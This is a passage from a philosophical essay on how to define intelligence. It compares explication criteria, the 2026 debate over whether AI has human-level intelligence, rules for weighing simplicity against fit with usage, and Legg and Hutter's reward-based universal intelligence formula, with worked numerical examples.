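More plausibly, people changed their minds about the tasks. Before chess programs existed, only humans could play a full game of chess, and they used their intelligence to do it, so it was reasonable to suppose that chess required intelligence. Computers then showed that searching through enormous numbers of possible moves was enough. People learned something about chess and could go on meaning the same thing by "intelligent". On this explanation, shifting usage is a problem mainly for definitions that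 list tasks, since a definition that describes how a system arrives at its solutions can stay the same while the list changes.

Wang defines intelligence as a *capacity* to adapt, and Rapaport passes on Daniel Schlegel's point that this wording matters. If an action counted as intelligent only when the system was adapting at the time, performing a task would stop being intelligent as soon as someone understood it well enough not to need to adapt. The definition would then have the same problem as Raphael's remark.

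### A dispute about machines in 2026

Much can depend on these differences in a recent argument that current AI systems have general intelligence, which Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. (This is the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, not the Chen who compared six definitions.) They begin with an informal definition: a system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues want to treat machines the same way, and they point out that current systems match human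 experts at many tasks.

They also object to sceptics who respond to each new success by predicting that machines will fail at a slightly harder task. This objection to the shifting standard is fair against anyone who names a task as proof of intelligence and withdraws it once a machine succeeds, but less fair against someone who never thought that success at a list of tasks was enough.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin takes that second view in the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He asks us to imagine a huge table that contains a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that only looked up replies in this table would pass any typed test, but no one would call it intelligent. Nobody could build such a table, because thirty characters can form 30^1000, or about 10^1477, different texts of 1,000 characters, and the visible universe has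 only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that this doesn't matter, because the example concerns what the concept includes. He thinks we call other people intelligent because we have reason to believe that they produce their answers much as we do, and that we have less reason to believe this of a computer.

Daniel Story finds a different weakness in the comment, which defines general intelligence by comparison with human cognitive tasks. When critics say that some of these tasks require a body, its authors call this an anthropocentric bias and argue that people would regard an alien who communicated only by radio as intelligent. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent, but says it would lack some of the abilities in the comment's definition, such as motor control. In Wang's terms, the definition depends on what humans happen to be able to do, while the reply to critics depends on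 a more general concept. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related objection, that the comment slips from discussing general intelligence to discussing "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that AGI has no agreed definition, and that many of the proposed definitions come from companies and are closely tied to the features of those companies' own products. It also reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI. Psychologists have long had a definition of general intelligence, based on the common factor in test results, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated largely without reference to it.

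Perhaps the most important disagreement is over learning. Critics of the *Nature* comment say that language models need vastly more data than a child does. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but if they also practised equally hard, Hand would say that the faster learner had the greater aptitude, and that aptitude is what "intelligent" ordinarily means. The two sides can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which master is more intelligent, because they are explicating different concepts, as Carnap thought the rival theorists of probability were.

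Part of the dispute, however, is about mathematics and evidence, and no choice of definition would settle that part. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible because producing it would require modeling a kind of system that mathematics cannot adequately model. The paper also argues that recent audits of testing methods seriously undermine the case from benchmark scores.

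### Splitting the concept

Carnap numbered the two meanings of "probability" as probability₁ and probability₂. One could do the same for "intelligence". Intelligence₁ would be competence, or what a system can already do across a range of intellectual tasks, and intelligence₂ would be aptitude, or how readily it acquires new competences. The father who compares mortgages then has more intelligence₁ than his daughter, though she may have more intelligence₂. The two chess masters have the same intelligence₁ but differ in intelligence₂.

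Several researchers already make a similar distinction. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which depends on what someone has learned, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmark scores measure skill rather than intelligence, since a developer can produce skill with enough training data. *Defining Intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) concludes that the evidence supports "artificial achievement and expertise" more than it supports artificial intelligence. Chollet, Gignac and Szodorai all reserve the word "intelligence" for one meaning and use different words for the other. This is tidier than numbering the meanings, but it requires deciding which one deserves the name.

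Chen is wary of splitting the concept because he wants "intelligent" to have the same meaning in "this AI agent is more intelligent than that one" as in "she is more intelligent than he". Otherwise two concepts would share one name, which he thinks would cause many unnecessary misunderstandings. His example is "complexity" in computer science, which refers to the use of time or space for an algorithm but generally to the number of layers for a neural network. Both concepts are useful, but no one can compare an algorithm's complexity with a network's.

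This would be a serious objection to having one concept for people and another for machines, because nobody could then compare a person with a machine. It is a much weaker objection to separating competence from aptitude, since both apply to people and machines. A researcher could compare a student with a language model on what each can do and on how much experience each needed to learn it. The misunderstandings Chen fears are more likely when people have two concepts in mind and don't say which they mean.

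Splitting intelligence into separate concepts has a drawback too, and the case for it is less clear than it was for probability, which Carnap split because he could find no broader concept that covered both meanings. In people, different intellectual abilities tend to go together. Chen cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.43 between intelligence tests and tests of complex problem solving. Differences in one therefore account for about 18% of the differences in the other, so the two are related but not the same. When such abilities go together, a single word is convenient and seldom misleads anyone. In machines they can differ much more, because a developer can train a system on enormous amounts of material. The argument for splitting is therefore stronger when a definition has to cover machines than when it covers only people.

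### Can one do without a definition?

Some authors would rather not define intelligence at all. In Minsky's dialogue, a critic asks him for a precise definition, and he replies that an author's job is to use words as other people do. By "intelligence" he means only what people usually mean, the ability to solve hard problems. The critic asks whether coral animals are then intelligent, since they build enormous reefs. Minsky says no, because each coral animal uses a procedure it inherited rather than solving the problem itself. The critic asks whether evolution is intelligent, since it found the procedure. Minsky says no, because people also use the word to emphasise speed, and evolution is very slow. Although he declined to give a precise definition, his answers in effect add two conditions to his short one.

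John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, wrote in *Defining intelligence* (1983) that defining it is "not very fruitful" for the field. He thought researchers needed to identify and study many separate mechanisms, such as searching, recognising patterns, learning from experience and drawing logical inferences. He still tentatively defined an intelligent entity as one that is good at understanding what it observes or is told about its situation, and good at deciding what to do, given its goals. He left "understanding", "goals" and several other terms undefined, and expected their meanings to depend on one another, so that only the whole set would connect with behaviour. He saw nothing unusual in this, since physicists do not define a charmed quark by a procedure for measuring it either.

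Rapaport doubts that concepts like intelligence have necessary and sufficient conditions. He thinks the instances of such a concept may have only family resemblances, sharing various features without any single feature common to them all. In his view, a one-sentence definition is then acceptable only in a dictionary or a quick overview, and anyone who wants to understand the subject needs at least an encyclopedia article. For AI itself he proposes "computational cognition", and he explains cognition with a list that includes belief, emotion, language, learning, perception and planning. Wang objects that such words are as vague as "intelligence". Rapaport answers that one purpose of research is to make each of them precise.

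This is a sensible way to organise a field, but it postpones some decisions that a researcher may need to make now. Wang argues that anyone who claims to work on AI already has a working definition, even if they don't state it, because it shows in what they choose to build and how they judge the results. An unstated definition can conflict with usage as badly as a stated one, and it is harder to criticise.

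The roboticist Alan Winfield proposes a compromise in *How Intelligent Is Your Intelligent Robot?* (2017). He distinguishes four kinds of intelligence, which come from a body's shape, membership of a swarm, individual learning and social life, and suggests scoring each robot or animal separately on all four. This keeps more of the variety in ordinary usage than a single number would, but it often doesn't settle which of two robots is more intelligent. One robot clearly ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on all four kinds and higher on at least one. If the scores were unrelated and there were no ties, this would settle only one comparison in eight. For the other seven, someone would have to decide how much each kind of intelligence counts.

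## How much should simplicity count against fit with usage?

Comparing definitions by Carnap's four criteria raises the same difficulty as ranking Winfield's robots. If one definition is closer to ordinary usage and another is simpler, a researcher has to decide which advantage matters more. Carnap, Wang and Chen each have a rule for deciding this, and their rules give simplicity very different weight.

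### Three rules for combining the criteria

Simplicity has the least influence under Carnap's rule. He wanted an explicatum to be "as simple as the more important requirements" of similarity, exactness and fruitfulness permit (quoted in *Working Definition*). In a passage that Chen quotes, Carnap added that scientists introduce many complicated concepts that turn out to be very useful. He said they generally consider simplicity only when several concepts achieve about the same and seem equally fruitful, and then prefer one that is markedly simpler. Simplicity is therefore only a tie-break, so being short can't make up for a definition doing clearly worse on the other criteria.

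Under Wang's weighted sum, it can. A researcher scores a definition on each criterion, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

total = *w*₁ × similarity + *w*₂ × exactness + *w*₃ × fruitfulness + *w*₄ × simplicity

Each researcher decides how much weight to give each criterion. Wang doesn't expect anyone to measure the scores precisely, and thinks they are mostly useful for comparing two definitions on one criterion at a time. He doesn't seem to give simplicity much weight himself. He admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition, but doesn't think these make up for its problems with similarity and fruitfulness.

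Chen first rejects any definition that is significantly deficient on any criterion, then looks for the best balance among the rest. A very complicated definition therefore fails however well it does on the other criteria, which is not the case under Carnap's rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap listed his criteria to clarify what he had in mind, not as necessary conditions, so the minimum is Chen's addition. Above the minimum, simplicity seems to count for little with Chen. He turns down three of the four definitions he rates as very simple, because of faults on other criteria.

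### The same scores under different rules

Suppose a researcher gives three definitions marks out of ten. The numbers are invented, and only the arithmetic matters.

| Definition | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based | 4 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Adaptation-based | 6 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| List of ten abilities | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

The reward-based definition scores well on everything except similarity. The list stays closest to usage but is by far the most complicated. The adaptation-based definition has no very low mark, but it doesn't come first on anything either. Each of the three can win:

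| Rule | Reward | Adaptation | List | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 28 | 24 | 23 | Reward |
| Weighted sum, weights 4, 2, 2, 1 | 55 | 52 | 60 | List |
| Weighted sum, weights 4, 1, 1, 2 | 49 | 50 | 49 | Adaptation |
| Minimum of 5 on every criterion | fails | passes | fails | Adaptation |
| Tie-break, first three criteria | 19 | 16 | 21 | Reward |

With equal weights, the reward definition wins comfortably. A researcher who cares most about similarity might choose weights of 4, 2, 2 and 1. The list definition then wins with 4 × 8 + 2 × 7 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 60 points. Weights of 4, 1, 1 and 2 favour a definition that is simple and fairly close to usage, and the adaptation definition wins by one point.

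A minimum of 5 on every criterion excludes reward, which has only 4 for similarity, and the list, which has only 2 for simplicity, so adaptation wins as the only definition left. But the result depends on where the researcher sets the minimum. At 4, reward would also pass and beat adaptation on total points, and at 6, none of the three would pass.

Carnap's rule compares definitions by their total scores for similarity, exactness and fruitfulness, and uses simplicity only to break ties. If totals within 2 points of each other count as tied, the list definition (21) ties with the reward definition (19), and the rule favors the reward definition because it is simpler. If totals must be within 1 point to count as tied, the rule favors the list definition because its total is higher.

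Such a tie-break can produce a circular ranking. Suppose a fourth definition totals 17 on the first three criteria and scores 10 for simplicity. It ties with reward and beats it on simplicity, and reward beats the list in the same way. But the list beats the fourth definition outright, by 21 to 17. A researcher can avoid the circle by comparing simplicity only among definitions within 2 points of the highest total, in which case reward wins again.

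Simplicity can change which definition wins even if it counts for less than a third as much as each of the other three criteria. If those criteria have a weight of 1 each and simplicity has a weight of *s*, reward gets 19 + 9*s* points and the list gets 21 + 2*s*, so reward is ahead when *s* is more than 2/7.

Two researchers could therefore agree on every score and still choose different definitions, because the choice also depends on the rule for combining the scores. A researcher who knows the scores in advance can pick a rule that gives the answer they want. The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2023) admits in *Heuristics* that weighing up pros and cons in everyday decisions only makes him aware of how easily he could manipulate the process in favour of what he already prefers. One precaution is to settle the weights before scoring any definition.

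Williamson also describes a simpler rule, which psychologists call "take-the-best". A person using it ranks the considerations, decides by the highest one that distinguishes the options, and ignores the rest. Someone who ranked similarity first would choose the list, and someone who ranked any other criterion first would choose reward. The rule did surprisingly well against more elaborate methods in experiments by Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein. But they already knew the right answers, so they could score each method. Nobody has right answers to check definitions of intelligence against, so the choice of a rule has to rest on reasons for caring about simplicity.

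### Are simple definitions easier to use?

Some people regard the preference for simplicity as self-evident, and others think simpler concepts are more likely to be true. Wang gives a more practical reason, that simpler concepts are easier to use. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, compares the use of a long philosophical definition to a lawyer's task of applying complicated legislation to a particular case. A researcher using the list of ten abilities would have to assess all ten each time and then combine the results.

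This is a good reason to prefer the simpler of two definitions that serve the same purpose, but it is a weaker reason when the simpler one is further from ordinary usage. The effort comes in applying a definition, and even a short one, such as "success across all environments", can be very hard to apply.

People can also apply a complicated concept by using a simple test. Williamson's example of a rule of thumb is sniffing food to check whether it is still good to eat. A laboratory test would be more accurate, since food can go bad without smelling bad, but sniffing is quick and usually good enough. A full definition of "spoiled" could be as complicated as food scientists like, since cooks would seldom need it. Psychologists could similarly adopt a complicated definition of intelligence and use a short test that usually agrees with it, keeping the full definition for doubtful cases.

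How much ease of use matters depends on who needs the definition and how often. It matters a great deal to a company that wants to compare a thousand systems every week, but much less to a committee that has a year to compare two systems.

### When a definition fits usage too closely

A more ambitious argument is that close agreement with usage can be a fault. Scientists have a similar problem when they fit curves to measurements. Suppose that the true relation between two quantities is *y* = 2*x*, and that a scientist measures *y* at four points and gets one of them wrong, recording 7 instead of 6. The curve

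*y* = 2*x* − (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 4) / 2

passes exactly through all four measurements. The best-fitting straight line, *y* = 2.1*x*, misses every one of them slightly.

| *x* | True value | Measured | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | – | 10.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 12 | – | 12.6 | −8 |

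At the next two points the line is nearly right and the curve is far off, because the curve has reproduced the mistake. Unlike the curve, the line also helps to expose the mistake, since the measurement at *x* = 3 lies furthest from it. Scientists call the curve's failure overfitting. With enough adjustable numbers, or degrees of freedom, a formula can fit any set of measurements. For example, a polynomial with *n* adjustable numbers can fit any *n* measurements perfectly.

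Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that the danger of overfitting helps explain and justify scientists' preference for simple theories. They drew on work by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. By his standard, an extra adjustable number is worth adding only if it raises the log-likelihood, a common measure of fit, by more than one.

Williamson thinks philosophers have been overfitting for decades, and his main example is knowledge. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases that seem to refute a traditional theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most people would say it isn't knowledge.

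Philosophers responded to counterexamples by adding conditions to their definitions, using "and" when a definition let in too much and "or" when it left out too much. New counterexamples soon followed, and the definitions grew longer without reaching a final form. Williamson compares this to the way Ptolemaic astronomers added more circles whenever a planet was out of place. Minsky's answers about coral animals and evolution each added a condition to his definition of intelligence, and they could be the start of such a series.

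The argument depends on some of our verdicts about cases being wrong. Williamson traces many wrong verdicts to rules of thumb that usually work, such as the rule that small changes don't matter. If someone in London takes a step, we assume she is still in London, and we are nearly always right, though a step occasionally does take someone out of London. The same rule can mislead us about intelligence. Imagine a long row of animals from a person to a worm, each only very slightly less capable than the one before. At every step we would be inclined to say that if this animal is intelligent, the next one is too. But we would also say that the person is intelligent and the worm isn't. These verdicts can't all be right, so no definition can match them all.

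The less reliable the verdicts are, the further a definition can depart from them. Weinberg's motto in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* is "more noise means simpler curves", where noise means errors and the influence of things that should make no difference. He reports several experiments that found such influences on judgments about knowledge. People are less willing to say that someone in a Gettier case lacks knowledge if they have just read about a justified but false belief. In a memory experiment, participants read that a detective "thought" a suspect was guilty. Nearly half of those who read a Gettier version of the story later remembered the word as "knew".

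Weinberg concludes only that the simple theory, on which knowledge is justified true belief, could still be right. He accepts that most people deny knowledge in most Gettier cases, and he withdraws his earlier suggestion that these judgments vary between cultures, because later studies failed to confirm it. He also admits that philosophers don't yet have good tools for deciding how much fit to give up for how much simplicity. Akaike's penalty for complexity doesn't help, because nobody can calculate how likely a verdict would be if a given definition were correct.

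To apply Weinberg's motto to intelligence, one would need to know how noisy people's judgments about intelligence are. Disagreement between societies isn't enough to show this, because Taiwanese and American respondents may have different concepts that each group applies very consistently. If the same people judged a chess program differently after reading about a calculator than after reading about a child, that would be better evidence of noise.

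A simple definition also protects against only some kinds of error. If all four measurements in the example had been too high by 1, they would have fallen exactly on the line *y* = 2*x* + 1, and nothing would have looked wrong. Similarly, if people generally underrate the intelligence of anything that doesn't resemble them, a simple definition could reproduce that bias as closely as a complicated one.

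Short definitions can overfit too, because overfitting comes from flexibility. Williamson points out that a wave has only three adjustable numbers, for its height, frequency and starting position, but can fit all sorts of data if its frequency is high enough. Similarly, whatever a child does with her marshmallows, someone can name a reward that she was maximising. If we may choose the reward after seeing what she did, even a short reward-based definition gains no support from agreeing with usage.

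### Is there a truth to miss?

The argument from curve fitting works because *y* has a true value at *x* = 3, and the measurement differed from it. It is unclear what would correspond to this value when someone chooses a definition of intelligence. If an explicatum is only more or less satisfactory, as Carnap held, then ordinary speakers who refuse to call a chess program intelligent are not making the same kind of error, because there is no correct definition for their verdict to differ from.

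Someone explicating a concept also has less need of the argument. Zoologists could drop whales from the class of fish without first proving that sailors had made a mistake, because the narrower class was more useful to them. Olsson (2017), in *Explicationist Epistemology and Epistemic Pluralism*, observes that explication is immune to the Gettier problem for this sort of reason, and that it allows more than one acceptable result. Weinberg agrees that an explicator could keep several versions of the concept of knowledge for different intellectual tasks.

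Williamson takes the long series of failed definitions as evidence that words like "know" and "cause" have no correct definition of the kind philosophers wanted. Explication weakens this conclusion, because a definition that fails to capture exactly what a word means may still be a good replacement for that meaning. From the standpoint of explication, Olsson calls Williamson's argument for treating knowledge as undefinable an overreaction to the Gettier problem. Similarly, none of the definitions of intelligence that Legg and Hutter collected matches usage perfectly, but one of them could still be a good explicatum.

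This reply seems right about the choice of a definition as a whole, but explication also involves some facts that a researcher can get wrong, such as how people use the word. Suppose a psychologist collects 200 verdicts about which animals, people and machines are intelligent, and writes a definition with enough clauses to match them all. Some of those verdicts will be slips, or will depend on how she worded the question. Her definition could then predict the next 200 verdicts worse than a shorter one would, which would make it less similar to ordinary usage than it appears. She could check this by writing the definition from half of the verdicts and testing it on the other half.

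The other fact is which laws hold. A definition that follows every peculiarity of usage may pick out a class about which there is little to discover, as the popular concept of fish did. The worry about overfitting here is that the definition will be unfruitful, and research can test whether it is.

### Can a simple definition outweigh counterexamples?

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, gives a reason to think that a definition can be wrong about what a word means. He relies on the philosopher David Lewis's account of meaning, in which properties are natural to the extent that they mark real similarities between things. Having an electric charge, for example, is more natural than being grue. A word means whichever property has the best combination of naturalness and fit with how people use the word. If a highly natural property fits most of our usage, the word can mean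 that property even though we apply the word wrongly in some cases.

Weatherson's treatment of whales shows how this differs from explication. Brun saw nothing wrong with the older concept of fish, but Weatherson thinks people who said long ago that whales are fish were wrong, because even then "fish" meant the more natural class. If he is right, a simple definition of intelligence could contradict some common opinions and still state what the word has meant all along, so Strawson's complaint about changing the subject would not apply.

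Weatherson proposes four tests for a philosophical definition. It should conflict with as few intuitions as possible, have no unacceptable theoretical consequences, use theoretically significant terms to pick out something theoretically significant, and be simple. The definition of knowledge as justified true belief does badly on the first test because of Gettier's cases, but Weatherson thinks it may do better than its rivals on the other three. He considers it possible, though perhaps not likely, that this is reason enough to keep the definition and give up the intuition.

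He gives some counterexamples less weight than others. A weak intuition counts for less than a strong one, and many people give less weight to obscure or fantastic cases. Maudlin's impossibly large table of replies might count for less for this reason. A counterexample also counts for less if we can explain why it misleads us. Ryle, for example, thought that an ordinary act such as scratching one's head is neither voluntary nor involuntary. The philosopher Paul Grice replied that it is voluntary, and that saying so sounds odd only because we rarely have reason to say it. A similar explanation might apply to Hand's remark that it would be odd to ask what an intelligent person is intelligent at. The question might sound odd because it is unusual rather than because it makes no sense.

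Simplicity can outweigh only so much conflict with usage, as Weatherson accepts. He mentions the theory that a person knows something whenever the person exists and the thing is true. This theory is systematic and very short, but it is false because it conflicts with nearly everything we say about knowledge. Defining intelligence by the time someone takes to run 100 metres fails for the same reason.

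It is harder to tell whether there is a natural property anywhere near our use of "intelligent". Weatherson concedes that some words have none. "Blue" covers a rather arbitrary part of the spectrum, and no slightly different part would be much more natural. He thinks "knows" is unlike "blue", partly because we rely on knowledge when we reason from one case to another. Intelligence supports such reasoning fairly well when we consider only people, whose intellectual abilities tend to go together, and less well when we include machines. The case for a simple and natural definition is therefore weaker for the general concept that Wang and Chen want than for a concept that covers only people.

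A short definition can also be unnatural even when its parts are natural. Weatherson reports an objection from the philosopher Peter Klein that justified true belief combines two quite different things: beliefs that are justified in some sense because they are true, and beliefs that are both justified and true by coincidence. Williamson reaches a similar conclusion from formal models in which anyone with a justified belief in "this" also has a justified belief in "this or that", whatever "that" may be. If "that" happens to be true, the justified-true-belief theory counts the belief in "this or that" as knowledge, as it did with Jones's Ford and Brown's trip to Barcelona. Williamson calls the resulting category artificial and gerrymandered. A definition of intelligence as the speed of solving equations is equally short, and it groups a mathematician who understands the equations with a program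 that follows a fixed procedure.

Williamson favours simple theories, but this kind of defence of justified true belief doesn't persuade him. He says its defenders would have to identify the rule of thumb that misleads us about Gettier cases, give independent evidence that we use it, show how it produces the wrong verdicts, and explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief rather than to something closer to the rule. He knows of no promising attempt to do any of this. The same demands are reasonable for intelligence. If someone defines it as problem solving, concludes that a pocket calculator has a little of it, and says that ordinary speakers disagree because they are prejudiced against calculators, they need evidence of that prejudice from cases that don't involve the disputed definition.

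Even if all this could be done, naturalness would be hard to use in practice. Weinberg doubts that any investigation could tell us whether justified true belief is more natural than true belief from a reliable process. Comparing maximising reward with adapting to an environment would be no easier. In *Epistemological Naturalness*, Drobňák (2018) says that the standard reading of Lewis measures a property's naturalness by the length of its definition in terms of fundamental properties. Nobody can define adaptation or reward in terms of mass and charge. Weatherson himself later criticised this reading and proposed measuring naturalness by how much evidence people need to form a belief, though he still regards the older theory as a useful guide.

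The arguments from overfitting and naturalness also make it risky to score simplicity separately in a weighted sum. If a simple definition is better because it predicts new verdicts more accurately, that should count towards its similarity score, and if it is better because a natural concept occurs in more laws, that should count towards its fruitfulness score. A researcher whose scores already include these merits would count them twice by adding points for simplicity. Double counting could decide the result in the invented example, where the list leads reward by 21 to 19 before simplicity is scored.

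There is one good reason to temporarily treat simplicity as more than a tie-breaker. As Chen points out, only later research can show whether a definition is fruitful. Anyone who has to choose before then can treat simplicity as a provisional sign of fruitfulness, and should rely on it less as results come in.

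## What does a reward-based definition gain and lose by being simple?

John McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) gives one of the shortest definitions of intelligence in terms of goals: "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." The word "computational" leaves out everything else that helps someone succeed. If two people can plan a house equally well but only one is strong enough to carry the bricks, they are equally intelligent by McCarthy's definition.

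In the same article, McCarthy asked whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that did not refer to human intelligence, and answered "Not yet." He explained that researchers could not yet say in general which kinds of computation they wanted to call intelligent.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton is more satisfied with the definition. He and Andrew Barto wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In a short essay, *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), Sutton calls McCarthy's definition one of the best.

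### Does a thermostat have a goal?

Sutton likes that McCarthy's definition makes intelligence a matter of degree and allows for several kinds. A person, a chess program, a corporation and a thermostat all achieve goals to some extent. He admits that this will disappoint people who want a sharp line between intelligent and unintelligent things, but he thinks there shouldn't be one.

Thermostats make it hard for the definition to match ordinary usage. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold and off when the room gets warm, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. The definition could exclude it on the grounds that it only seems to have a goal, but would then need to explain what it takes to really have one, and would no longer be short.

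Sutton answers that whether a system has a goal depends on the observer as well as the system, an idea he connects with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A thermostat has a goal for a homeowner, who can best predict and control it by thinking of it as keeping the temperature constant, but not for a repairer, who needs to know how its parts work. Similarly, a weak chess player does best to assume that a chess program is trying to checkmate him, while its programmer may find it easier to predict and beat by remembering how few moves ahead it searches.

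Sutton therefore adds a second sentence to McCarthy's definition to explain that a goal-achieving system is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms." He repeated the longer version in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020).

The extra sentence makes the definition less simple without bringing it much closer to ordinary usage. The homeowner would still have to call her thermostat slightly intelligent, which few homeowners do. The sentence also makes the definition less exact, because the homeowner and the repairer can disagree about whether the thermostat has a goal and both be right. They would have to agree on a point of view before they could compare the thermostat's intelligence with a dog's.

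Sutton's definition at least avoids the worst consequence of Minsky's, which implies that people would stop being intelligent once psychologists understood them. Even someone who knew every mechanism in a chess champion's brain would find it easier to predict that she will win than to predict what each of her nerve cells will do.

Sutton has also suggested using reward to make "goal" more exact. In an AIhub interview, he called reward a modern way to formulate a goal and said that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition."

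### Building the universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter (2007) had already worked out a definition of this kind in mathematical detail in *Universal Intelligence*. They turn their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula through a series of choices, several of them made for simplicity.

They first divide the world into an agent and an environment, which take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is to always guess one. If the coins might be biased, a better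 agent counts the results and changes its guess when the evidence is strong enough.

The first simplification is to use one reward signal for all goals. An agent needs a way to learn its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one, and explaining it in words would exclude dogs and cats, which don't understand language well enough. Legg and Hutter instead give the agent a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good its current situation is. Animal trainers do much the same with treats. In a narrow sense a dog's goal is always to get more treats, but a trainer can use them to teach it many tricks.

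A reward-based definition doesn't need a separate definition of "goal" or Sutton's observer, since the goal is whatever the environment rewards. But the measure ignores any aims the agent already has. A cat that could easily find its way through a maze to food, but isn't hungry, would score as badly as a cat that couldn't.

A reward-based definition also needs a rule for adding up rewards over time. Suppose one agent gets a reward of 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent has a total of 90 and the explorer has only 36. Their totals are equal after 640 cycles, and the explorer is ahead from then on.

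Researchers usually handle this by discounting, which means multiplying a reward by a fixed number below 1 for each cycle of delay. If that number is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 at ten cycles away and just over 0.004 at a hundred. An agent then has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter object that for any such limit, some task requires looking further ahead. They also want a single definition, and discounting would give a different one for each choice of the number.

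They therefore drop the discount and admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. This removes a free parameter but doesn't settle how to compare early rewards with late ones. That weighting is now built into each environment, because rewards that go on forever can stay below a fixed total only if they eventually become very small.

To make "a wide range of environments" exact, Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could simulate. These can involve chance, since a program can compute the probability that a coin will land heads even if it can't predict the next toss. They exclude environments that no program could simulate, because most of these would have little structure to learn from and no computer could use them in a test. The rule is short, and nobody has to choose environments by hand.

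But there are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give an environment a weight of 2 to the power of minus *K*, where *K* is the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves the weight. The complete formula is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in the set *E*. The symbols have the following meanings:

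- *π* is the agent, or more exactly a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- *μ* is an environment, which is a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes *μ* on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
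- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in *μ*, averaged over everything that might happen there.
- Υ(*π*), pronounced "upsilon", is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how difficult it is. An environment might have a vast number of intricate rules and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its weight would be tiny because of its complexity, even though it would be perfectly easy.

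Unlike an IQ score, the formula has no subtests, hand-picked weights or adjustment against other people's results. It also ranks some simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random does badly in almost every environment. One that keeps a table of which actions have brought the best rewards after each observation does better, and one whose table covers the last two steps does better still.

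Legg and Hutter also place the first table-keeping agent above Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. If someone had changed the rules, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers adapted it. Many people would count this flexibility as part of intelligence, and a very short formula captures it.

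The main practical drawback is that nobody can calculate the intelligence score the definition assigns, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that describes something. Legg and Hutter defend this by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every kind. If randomness meant passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer a clean definition, even if the tests for it are imperfect.

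This is a good reason to leave ease of measurement out of the definition. But the formula is useful for comparing real agents only if some test approximates it reasonably well, and the weights make that harder than it seems.

### A specialist against a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest descriptions are 2, 3 and 5 bits long. A specialist gets the full reward in the first but only 0.2 in each of the others, and a generalist gets 0.6 in all three.

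| Environment | Description length | Weight | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The specialist's score is 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.03125 × 0.2, or about 0.281. The generalist's is 0.6 times the sum of the weights, or about 0.244. The specialist scores higher, although it does badly in two of the three environments.

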